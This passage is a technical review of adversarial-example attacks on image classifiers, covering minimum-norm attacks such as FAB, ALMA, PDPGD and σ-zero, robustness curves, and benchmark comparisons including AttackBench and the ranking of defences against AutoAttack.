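APGD_min, introduced by Scionis and colleagues in 2026, applies the same idea to Auto-PGD, one of the strongest bounded attacks under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It starts from the same distance estimate as FMN. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far, and after a failure it expands the radius. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. The attack returns to the best adversarial example so far at Auto-PGD's usual checkpoints.

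The alternative is to run Auto-PGD repeatedly in a binary search over budgets. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) timed this on 128 CIFAR-10 images. Five rounds took 18 to 20 seconds and gave a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.054, while one run of a tuned FMN took about 5 seconds and gave 0.053. The time for FMN excludes the tuning. Five rounds of binary search can only locate each distance to within 0.004, so the two median distances are equally good.

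### Following the boundary

FAB, by Croce and Hein, builds the tangent approximation of the boundary at each step, as DeepFool does, but finds the nearest point on it that is also a valid image. In the two-pixel example, this gives the correct valid distance of 0.38 at once. DeepFool's perturbation has length 0.30, but clipping it to make the image valid restores the original answer.

FAB also uses the original image x at every step. If dᵢ is the shortest valid step from the current input xᵢ to the approximate boundary, and d₀ is the shortest one from x to that same boundary, the next input is

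xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − m)(xᵢ + ηdᵢ) + m(x + ηd₀)

Here η is slightly above 1 to push the input past the boundary. The mixing weight m is at most 0.1 by default. When the model misclassifies the new input, FAB also moves it a tenth of the way back towards x.

The earlier ellipse example shows why the second term helps. DeepFool reached the point (1.2, 0.9) with a perturbation of length 0.447, while the minimum length was 0.350. With a tangent approximation built at that point, the shortest perturbation from the original input to the approximate boundary is (0.112, 0.335), which has length 0.353. Like SuperDeepFool, the second term uses the gradient near the boundary to choose the direction. FAB gives this term only a small weight because the approximation may be poor far from xᵢ.

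The 2019 attack by Brendel and colleagues starts on the other side, from an image that already gets a wrong answer. A binary search along the line to the original finds a point near the boundary. Each step s then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖r + s‖ subject to L + ∇L·s = 0 and ‖s‖₂ ≤ R

with the pixel limits as a further constraint. The equation keeps the input on the approximate boundary, and the radius R keeps the step short enough for the approximation to hold. This suits networks whose scores are nearly flat around the original image, because the attack computes its gradients at the boundary instead.

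The attack depends on a suitable starting image, however. In *σ-zero*'s ℓ0 tests against one robust CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on only 14.7% of images when it had to find its own starting points, but on every image when it was given an adversarial starting image.

### Adjusting the weight during the search

Multiplier methods keep the weighted sum of the penalty methods, but correct the weight as they go. The usual form, the augmented Lagrangian, minimises

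‖r‖² + (1/2β) · max(0, μ + βL)²

and then updates the multiplier by μ ← max(0, μ + βL). While the classifier is still right, L is positive and μ grows, which puts more pressure on the answer. Once the classifier is wrong, L is negative, μ falls, and size matters more. In the two-pixel example with β = 0.1, full minimisation in each round gives:

| Round | Multiplier μ | Perturbation size | Lead L remaining |
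|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.241 | 0.296 |
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.274 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.288 | 0.059 |

The multiplier is approaching 0.12, the smallest weight c at which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeds on the same image. Their attack finds this weight by trying many values, while a multiplier method finds it in a single run.

ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks), which Rony and colleagues published in 2021, takes one gradient step per update instead of minimising fully. It uses a different penalty function from the one above, smooths the multiplier by averaging it over recent steps, and divides L by a gap between logits so that their scale doesn't matter.

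PDPGD (Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent), by Matyasko and Chau, also raises and lowers a multiplier λ, but handles the size of the perturbation separately:

r ← prox(r − αλ∇L)

The prox operator shrinks the result in the chosen norm. For ℓ1, it moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets entries with a smaller magnitude than that to zero. If the amount is 0.1, the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0.05, 0) becomes (0.2, −0.3, 0, 0). This is useful because the ℓ1 norm has a kink at zero, so ordinary gradient steps rarely leave an entry at exactly zero.

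### Counting changed values

The ℓ0 norm gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Reducing one pixel's change from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the count of changed values the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth function:

Σᵢ rᵢ² / (rᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.003 as 0.01. The attack sums these counts, divides the sum by the number of input values and adds the result to max(L, 0). While the model's answer is right, gradient steps mostly lower L. Once the answer is wrong, max(L, 0) is constant and the steps only lower the count. The attack therefore alternates between the two aims without a weight c.

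The smooth function leaves many tiny changes that still count in full under the true ℓ0 norm, so σ-zero sets all changes below a threshold to zero after every step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly after each success and falls after each failure. Against one robust CIFAR-10 network, the complete attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 input values, while versions without the threshold changed more than 3,000.

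The σ-zero paper compares σ-zero with other minimum-norm attacks, each run for 1,000 steps. The table shows the median number of changed values and the time per image. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image. The attack by Brendel and colleagues started from an image that was already adversarial.

| Network | PDPGD | FMN | Brendel and colleagues | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained with extra data | 63, 0.6 s | 26, 0.6 s | 16, 4.7 s | 11, 0.7 s |
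| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 75, 0.4 s | 52, 0.2 s | 34, 5.3 s | 32, 0.4 s |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | not given | 12, 0.7 s | 7, 232 s | 5, 1.2 s |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | not given | 58, 4.3 s | 31, 178 s | 23, 5.7 s |

FMN changed up to 2.5 times as many values as σ-zero. The attack by Brendel and colleagues came closer to σ-zero's count, but it took several minutes per image on ImageNet.

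### Sizes and costs under ℓ2

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared SuperDeepFool with six other attacks. The table gives their results for an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 and a strongly defended MNIST network:

| Attack | ResNet-50: median ℓ2, gradients | MNIST: success rate | MNIST: median ℓ2, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31, 23 | 93.4% | 5.31, 43 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.21, 82,667 | 4.6% | none, 90,000 |
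| DDN | 0.17, 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.46, 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.10, 1,000 | 89.1% | 1.34, 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10, 900 | 99.98% | 3.34, 10,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10, 100 | 100% | 1.26, 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09, 37 | 100% | 1.37, 52 |

On ResNet-50, DeepFool's perturbations were about three times as long as ALMA's, but ALMA computed four times as many gradients. Carlini and Wagner's attack did worse than ALMA despite using several hundred times as much computation. SuperDeepFool had the smallest median perturbation and used less than half as much computation as ALMA.

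On the defended MNIST network, ALMA's median perturbation was 8% smaller than SuperDeepFool's, but ALMA needed about 20 times as much computation. The attacks' medians differed much more on this network than on an undefended MNIST network, where they were all between 1.34 and 1.37. DeepFool was not tested on the undefended network.

Strong defences can leave a network's scores nearly flat around the original image, or make its gradients noisy. Pintor and colleagues suggest that this is why FMN sometimes does worse than other attacks on such networks. It may also explain why Carlini and Wagner's attack, which starts from the original image and needs a useful gradient there, failed on 95% of the MNIST images.

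Gradient counts are only a rough measure of computation. The comparison seems to count one gradient per step for FAB on CIFAR-10 but ten on MNIST, although both datasets have ten classes. In a timed test on an ordinary WRN-28-10, SuperDeepFool took 0.48 seconds, FMN 1.42, ALMA 1.71, FAB 2.33 and Carlini and Wagner's attack 735.

A bigger caveat is that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and chose their competitors' settings. They tried 100 and 1,000 steps for DDN, FMN, FAB and ALMA and reported the better result. Other settings can change the ranking. Pintor and colleagues tested a defended MNIST network from the same source, possibly the same network, and DDN's median was 1.15 with one setting for all images. That is lower than every median in the table, including DDN's own 1.46. The two papers may have used different versions of the network or different test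 images, but the gap is too large to treat the table's MNIST ranking as settled.

### Steps and tuning

The results of fixed-length attacks depend on how many steps the user allows. On the defended MNIST network, FMN's success rate was 89% with 1,000 steps but only 67.8% with 100. ALMA still succeeded on nearly every image with 100 steps, but its median perturbation was four times as large. With DeepFool and SuperDeepFool, the user doesn't have to choose a number of steps because the attacks stop on their own.

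Extra steps help much less on undefended networks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested FMN against an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget of 4. Going from 100 to 500 steps raised its success rate from 95.96% to 96.40%.

FMN shrinks both α and γ on a schedule that spans the whole run, so a 100-step run differs from the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run. The steps become small sooner in the shorter run, which leaves less time to explore.

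To measure the effect of other settings, Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points. They then compared two ways of choosing among the results: keeping the best for each image, or using the single setting that worked best overall. The table shows median ℓ2 distances:

| Attack | Defended MNIST: best per image | Defended MNIST: one setting | Robust CIFAR-10: best per image | Robust CIFAR-10: one setting |
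|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 2.97 | 16.30 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Brendel and colleagues | 1.61 | 4.57 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| DDN | 0.79 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| FMN | 0.94 | 1.56 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The four attacks are within 8% of one another on CIFAR-10 when each is scored by its best result for each image. When each attack uses one setting for all images, the gap between the best and worst attacks is 30% on CIFAR-10 and fourteenfold on MNIST. Much of the apparent difference between the algorithms therefore comes from how well a single setting suits every image.

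HO-FMN automates the tuning. Mura and colleagues rewrote FMN so that users can swap its loss, optimiser and step-size schedule, which gave 12 usable combinations. For each combination, a Bayesian search tries 32 settings. It uses the results so far to model how the median perturbation size depends on the settings, then picks the next ones to try based on that model. Tuning one combination took about four and a half minutes on a batch of 128 images, so all 12 would take just under an hour per network.

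Mura and colleagues tested the result on 12 robust networks under ℓ∞, using images they had not tuned on. The top-ranked combination lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the original FMN. On six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, that combination kept FMN's usual optimiser and schedule and replaced only the loss, using the DLR loss from AutoAttack. Because the DLR loss is insensitive to the scale of the logits, one step size probably suits more images.

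They also report beating Auto-PGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, but this compares whichever of three tuned combinations did best on the test images with the better of two versions of Auto-PGD. The top-ranked combination alone won on four networks, lost on four and tied on one. It won on all three ImageNet networks.

### Limiting the change to each value

An ℓ1 attack can use its whole budget on a few large changes. To test whether such attacks need to, Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single value and ran three ℓ1 attacks (FMN, Auto-PGD and SLIDE) against undefended networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. At the tightest caps that did so, the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%.

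The attack has to apply the cap during the search. With a cap of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FMN succeeded on 91.9% of images when it applied the cap at every step. When Shirian and colleagues clipped FMN's finished perturbations, only 3.8% still worked, compared with 46.7% for Auto-PGD. Clipping undoes FMN's perturbations more easily than Auto-PGD's because FMN's end just past the decision boundary.

Auto-PGD's success rate against an ImageNet transformer rose from 63.5% without a cap on perturbation size to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. A cap only rules perturbations out, so every perturbation that succeeded under the cap was also available without it, and the uncapped attack missed some of them. Even a strong attack can therefore be far from the best result after 100 steps.

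### Smallest perturbations that transfer

Black-box attackers often craft adversarial examples on a substitute model and then use them against the real target. Minimum-norm perturbations transfer poorly between the two models because they end just past the substitute's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is usually in a slightly different place. Bounded attacks transfer better but use larger perturbations than necessary.

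*HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. It runs a bounded attack on the source and tests the result on the target, doubling the budget until the target gives a wrong answer. It then uses binary search to find a smaller budget that still works. Suppose the boundary in the attack's direction is 0.30 away for the source and 0.36 away for the target, so the source's minimal perturbation would fail on the target. HORNET might try budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, where it first succeeds, and then 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and 0.3625. After these seven queries to the target, it would have a perturbation less than 1% longer than necessary in that direction.

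Wu and colleagues combined HORNET with 41 implementations of bounded attacks and tested it on 42 pairs of source and target models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They report that it produced smaller perturbations and transferred more reliably than earlier methods.

HORNET's binary search can miss a smaller budget that would have worked, because it assumes that if one budget works, every larger one does too. This may not hold, since the attack crafts a new example for each budget without using the target's gradients. The result is still an upper bound on the target's minimal distance, but often a loose one, because the perturbation's direction comes from another model.

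## Putting both kinds of attack on one scale

Researchers can compare minimum-norm and bounded attacks by turning the results of each into a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget ε.

### From distances to a curve

This section uses Scionis and colleagues' notation ρ(ε) for robust accuracy at budget ε, which is different from ρ_adv. If misclassified images have distance zero, a perfect attack's success rate ASR(ε) is the cumulative distribution of the minimal distances Δ(x) over a test set, and ρ(ε) is the share of images with distances larger than ε. The ρ(ε) curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, steps down at each image's distance and reaches zero at the largest one. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed reporting such curves instead of results at a single budget.

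The median distance is the budget at which ASR(ε) reaches 50%. The mean distance is the area under the curve. To see why, take a single image with distance d. Its own curve is 1 for budgets below d and 0 from there on, so the area under it is d. The curve for a test set of N images is the average of the N single-image curves, so its area is the average of their areas:

∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) Σ ∫₀^∞ 1[Δ(x) > ε] dε = (1/N) Σ Δ(x)

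Here 1[Δ(x) > ε] is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

DeepFool's ratio ρ_adv is also an area. Let the budget be a share t of each image's own norm, so that an image x may change by up to t‖x‖. Then

ρ_adv = ∫₀^∞ (share of images with Δ(x)/‖x‖ > t) dt

In the earlier example of a bright and a dark photograph, the relative distances were 1% and 2%. The curve stays at 100% until t = 1%, then at 50% until t = 2%, so the area under it is 1% + 0.5% = 1.5%, the same as the average ratio. The curve starts at 100% even for an inaccurate classifier, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not count misclassified images as having a distance of zero.

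### Curves that cross

Suppose five images have minimal distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 3.0 for model A, and 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 for model B.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance (area under the curve) | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| Median distance | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 60% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1 | 20% | 0% | A |

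All four rows are correct. Model B's curve is at or above A's until the budget reaches 0.9, when the attack succeeds on B's last two images and one of A's is still classified correctly. That one image accounts for 60% of A's mean. B is the better choice for someone who expects attackers to stay below 0.5, regardless of the mean.

The ranking of two models by robustness can also change more than once as the budget grows. Suppose one model has distances of 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35, and another has 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.45. The first is more robust at budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 and the second at 0.2 and 0.4, although both have a mean distance of 0.25. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that, for any two lists of budgets with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier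 is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second.

They also found reversals among real networks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four networks with the same architecture and different robust training methods:

| ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin regularisation with adversarial training | Margin regularisation for several norms |
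|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Across the three budgets, adversarial training falls from first place to third and then to last. All three are within the range CIFAR-10 papers normally use, so an author could pick the one that favors a preferred method. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one budget, and five covered the whole range.

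A comparison between classifiers can depend on the norm as well as the budget. For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖q, and only ‖w‖q depends on the norm. Switching norms therefore stretches or shrinks the whole curve by a single factor, but that factor can differ between classifiers. With weights of (3, 4), switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ changes the divisor from 5 to 7, while with weights of (5, 0) it stays at 5. Risse and colleagues show that two linear classifiers' curves can cross under one norm but not under another.

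### Converting results in both directions

To get a bounded result from a minimum-norm attack, we count the distances at or below ε. One run serves every budget.

Estimating a minimum distance with a bounded attack requires a search over budgets for each image. *AttackBench* starts the attack at a budget of 1 under ℓ2 or 1/255 under ℓ∞. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a budget that failed and a larger one that worked. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between them, up to ten runs in all. If an image's true ℓ2 distance is 0.7, a perfect attack would succeed at 1 and fail at 0.5, and the search would then try 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and so on. After ten runs, the smallest budget that worked would be 0.7012, which is 0.2% too large.

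Searching for ε separately for each image also removes the disadvantage that the fast gradient sign method had in the 2015 comparison, which used one ε for all images.

However, the ten runs have to share the attack's computation. With a limit of 2,000 queries, each run gets about 200, enough for 100 steps with one forward and one backward pass each. A minimum-norm attack can use all 2,000 on one search.

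### The optimality score

Of two attacks on the same network, the better one has the smaller area under its curve. Areas from different networks are harder to combine because they also depend on each network's accuracy and robustness. *AttackBench* therefore scores each attack against the best curve that the tested attacks can produce in combination.

For each image, take the smallest distance found by any attack in the pool. These distances form the pool's best curve. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this curve reaches zero, which is the largest of the distances. The optimality score of an attack is

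score = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under the pool's best curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The product ρ(0)·ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds within ε₀, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the pool's best distance on every image scores 1, or 100%.

The published formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ(0), which must be a mistake. The best curve is zero at ε₀, so the formula would reduce to the attack's area divided by the best area, and worse attacks would get higher scores. The accompanying text describes the term as the accuracy on unaltered images, and Scionis and colleagues write it as ρ(0).

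Suppose the pool's best distances are those of model B: 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. An attack finds 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2 for the first four images and fails on the fifth. ε₀ is 0.9 and ρ(0) is 1, so their product is 0.9. The pool's area is 0.80. The attack's area up to 0.9 is 0.84, since a failure or any distance above 0.9 counts as 0.9. The score is (0.9 − 0.84)/(0.9 − 0.80) = 60%. Cutting off the area at ε₀ keeps the score finite even when an attack fails.

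The score does not measure how much larger an attack's perturbations are than the best ones. For example, an attack whose perturbations are always 50% larger than the best scores 0 on model B, because even its smallest perturbation, 1.05, is above ε₀. The same attack scores 90% on model A, where ε₀ is 3.0, the attack's area is 1.2 and the best area is 1.0, since (3.0 − 1.2)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 0.9. The score on model A is this high because of one very robust image.

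The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool, because nobody knows the true minimum for large networks. A new attack that finds smaller perturbations lowers the scores of the others, even though their results have not changed. On small networks, where Marro and Lombardi had exact distances, a varied pool came within a few per cent of the minimum on average.

### What AttackBench found

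The benchmark covers 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. Each attack ran with its default settings and a limit of 2,000 queries per image. *AttackBench* enforces the limit without changing the attack's code, by wrapping the network in a program that counts forward and backward passes. Once an attack has used up its queries, the program returns only correct predictions and zero gradients. The program also records the smallest successful perturbation seen during the run, because some implementations return the last one they tried.

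An attack's overall score is its average over five CIFAR-10 networks or four ImageNet networks. The table gives the best attack of each kind:

| Dataset and norm | Best minimum-norm attack | Best bounded attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PGD-ℓ0, 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD-ℓ1, 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | PDPGD, 90.8% | Targeted APGD, 97.6% |
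| ImageNet, ℓ0 | σ-zero, 99.8% | PGD-ℓ0, 39.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | PDPGD, 97.3% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | DDN, 98.6% | Targeted APGD, 98.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

Which kind of attack works better depends on the norm. Bounded attacks do better under ℓ∞, the norm for which most of them were designed, and minimum-norm attacks do much better under ℓ0. Under ℓ2 the two kinds perform equally well, even though APGD has to divide its queries among ten runs. APGD took about two and a half times as long as DDN on CIFAR-10.

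The choice of implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. The toolbox version starts from five random points at each budget instead of one, so it runs out of queries before it tries the smaller budgets. Under ℓ2 on ImageNet, the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9%, while the original code scored 36.2%. AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, whereas the original code used cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues advise checking an implementation carefully before using it to evaluate a network.

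In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) recombined parts of known attacks into 576 attacks. They ranked these by how far each attack's accuracy curve was from the lowest accuracy that any of them achieved at each budget. The ranking depended strongly on the dataset, the attacker's constraints and whether the network had adversarial training. An average over five networks, as in AttackBench, may therefore be a poor guide to how attacks rank on a sixth.

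Some of the detailed scores in *AttackBench* look wrong. The TorchAttacks version of APGD made a single query per image on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and had a success rate of 5.2%. With one query, an attack can only check the original image, so the 5.2% must be images that the network already misclassified. The score should therefore be 0, but *AttackBench* lists it as 66.2%. Other attacks with very low success rates also have scores that the formula cannot produce. DeepFool's scores are probably more reliable, since the Foolbox version fooled 93% to 100% of images on each network.

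### Why DeepFool scores low

DeepFool is among the worst performers on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ2 it scored 40.6% in the Foolbox library and 32.3% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and under ℓ∞ it scored 46.8%. It stops as soon as the answer changes, so most of its allowance goes unused. The ℓ2 scores for each network give some idea of how much that costs. The table compares DeepFool with FAB, which builds the same linear approximations but keeps searching, and with the fast gradient method, which takes one step along the gradient and gets its size from the search over budgets:

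| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool: score, queries | FAB: score | Fast gradient method: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2%, 161 | 96.9% | 45.5% |
| Certified defence | 57.6%, 1,995 | 86.1% | 45.6% |
| Trained to resist unseen attacks | 27.1%, 181 | 97.4% | 25.6% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 0.9%, 101 | 1.2% | 38.6% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0%, 113 | 95.6% | 35.9% |

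On four of the networks, FAB scores 28 to 70 points higher than DeepFool. Early stopping probably explains much of the gap, but FAB also keeps pixels within their limits at each step and stays closer to the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports that adding several of FAB's features to DeepFool's scheme, one at a time, improved the results each time. No run in AttackBench changes only the stopping rule, so its share of the gap is unknown.

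DeepFool fooled the network with obscured gradients on every image, but almost always with perturbations larger than ε₀. FAB did no better despite its longer search, which suggests that the linear approximations themselves caused the failures. Without this network, DeepFool's average would be about 50% instead of 40.6%.

Extra queries alone don't help much either. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of DeepFool used all or nearly all of its 2,000 queries on four of the five networks, and scored lower than the Foolbox version on all four. The line-search comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues showed that DeepFool's error comes partly from the direction of its perturbations.

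The comparison from 2015 also changes under AttackBench's fairer conversion, which gives each image its own ε. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method needed ℓ∞ perturbations two to three times as large as DeepFool's. In AttackBench, the fast gradient sign method had the higher average ℓ∞ score, 62.9% against DeepFool's 46.8%. The 2015 networks had no defences, while four of the five networks behind these averages do. DeepFool's lowest ℓ∞ scores were again on the network that obscures gradients (0.9%, against 51.8% for the fast gradient sign method) and the one trained to resist unseen attacks (27% against 62%).

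### Combining attacks

No attack reached 100% in AttackBench, because different attacks do best on different images. Suppose one attack finds distances of 1 and 3 on two images, and another finds 3 and 1. Both attacks have the same curve and a mean distance of 2, but keeping the smaller distance for each image gives a mean of 1. Running every attack on every image would take too much computation, so Scionis and colleagues looked for small combinations of attacks that come close to the full pool's results.

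*Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, covers 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 test images each. Its pool of attacks contains seven minimum-norm attacks: σ-zero, FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDPGD, the related PDGD, and APGD_min, the minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. The pool excludes DeepFool, SuperDeepFool and FAB. Each attack could also start from random points or target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

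Scionis and colleagues built the combinations on 17 of the networks with a greedy method. Starting from an empty combination, it repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack would raise the average optimality score most per extra query, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. Of the 12,000 queries, PDGD received about half under ℓ2, and APGD_min received more than 60% under ℓ∞. On the 13 held-out networks, the average scores were within 0.4 points of those on the first 17.

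They then compared these ensembles with AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks. AutoAttack gives a result at only one budget, so they ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. The table gives results on the 13 held-out networks for the ensembles with 12,000 queries:

| Norm | Average optimality: AutoAttack, ensemble | Networks where the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack at the usual budget | Average robust accuracy at the usual budget |
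|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8%, 98.9% | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower under the ensemble |
| ℓ2 | 97.1%, 99.6% | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower under the ensemble |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2%, 99.6% | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack |

The ensembles are clearly stronger under ℓ2. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified at a budget of 3 and the ensemble left 15.5%. Relying on AutoAttack alone would have overestimated that network's robustness by almost a third.

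At the usual ℓ∞ budget, where people use AutoAttack most, it is still slightly better than the ensembles. Its lead averages 0.2 percentage points, though it reached 0.9 on one ImageNet network. It also needed fewer queries, averaging at most about 6,700 per image, because it stops on each image after the first success. The greedy method was designed for the whole curve rather than this budget. The ensembles' lead in ℓ∞ optimality is also small enough that drawing straight lines between AutoAttack's ten budgets could account for some of it.

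The pool contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, it can't properly evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or contain parts with no gradient. AutoAttack has some protection against this problem because it includes the black-box Square Attack. Adding black-box attacks to the pool would be straightforward in principle, since the method requires only a distance for each image, but the unit for measuring computation would have to change for attacks that make no backward passes.

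### Ranking defences by area

Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at each of ten budgets to see how much the ranking depends on the budget. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

Changes in rank can exaggerate small differences. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, eleven of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences had robust accuracies between 62% and 71%. Each accuracy was measured on 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.5 points. A difference of two or three points could therefore move a defence several places.

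Some reversals are much larger. At the usual ℓ2 budget, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, while another trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had 58.9%. The second network overtakes the first at larger budgets, and the area under its whole curve is slightly larger.

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by this area. For each image, they take the largest distance any defence achieves under the ensemble attack. These distances describe an imaginary defence that matches the best real one on every image. A defence's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary defence's curve.

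The area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, so this score is a defence's mean distance divided by a number that is the same for all defences. The 2026 ranking therefore orders defences by mean minimal distance, a measure close to the average Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used in 2015. Unlike the 2015 average, the 2026 measure uses much stronger attacks, counts misclassified images as having zero distance and doesn't divide by the norm of the input.

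It also has a weakness of any mean, which is that one large value can dominate it. Suppose we test models A and B on five inputs, and the larger of their two distances on each input is 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 3.0, with a mean of 1.22. A scores 1.0/1.22 = 82% and B scores 66%, because A has the distance of 3.0, although B is more robust at every budget from 0.2 up to 0.9. If we measure the area only up to a budget of 1, it is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so B ranks higher. But then someone has to choose the largest relevant budget, and ranking by area was meant to avoid that kind of choice.

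The same thing happens with real defences. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest ℓ∞ score, 87.7%, came third at the usual budget of 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 66.7%. The two networks ahead of it had robust accuracies of 67.9% and 67.8%, but scores of about 84%. Which of the three is best depends on whether changes larger than 8/255 matter, and Scionis and colleagues advise considering where on the curve robustness is needed.

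The ranking still depends on the norm. The network with the highest ℓ∞ score ranked 13th, 14th and 16th out of 20 under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks was in the top three under those three norms but 16th under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, however, three defences were in the top four under every norm.

Giving the attacks more queries changed the ranking very little: it was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm. Scionis and colleagues suggest using this to save computation. Further queries can only lower a defence's curve, so testing can stop if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000. The new defence has then done worse in the benchmark, but this doesn't prove that it is less robust, because a stronger attack might lower the older defence's curve even further.
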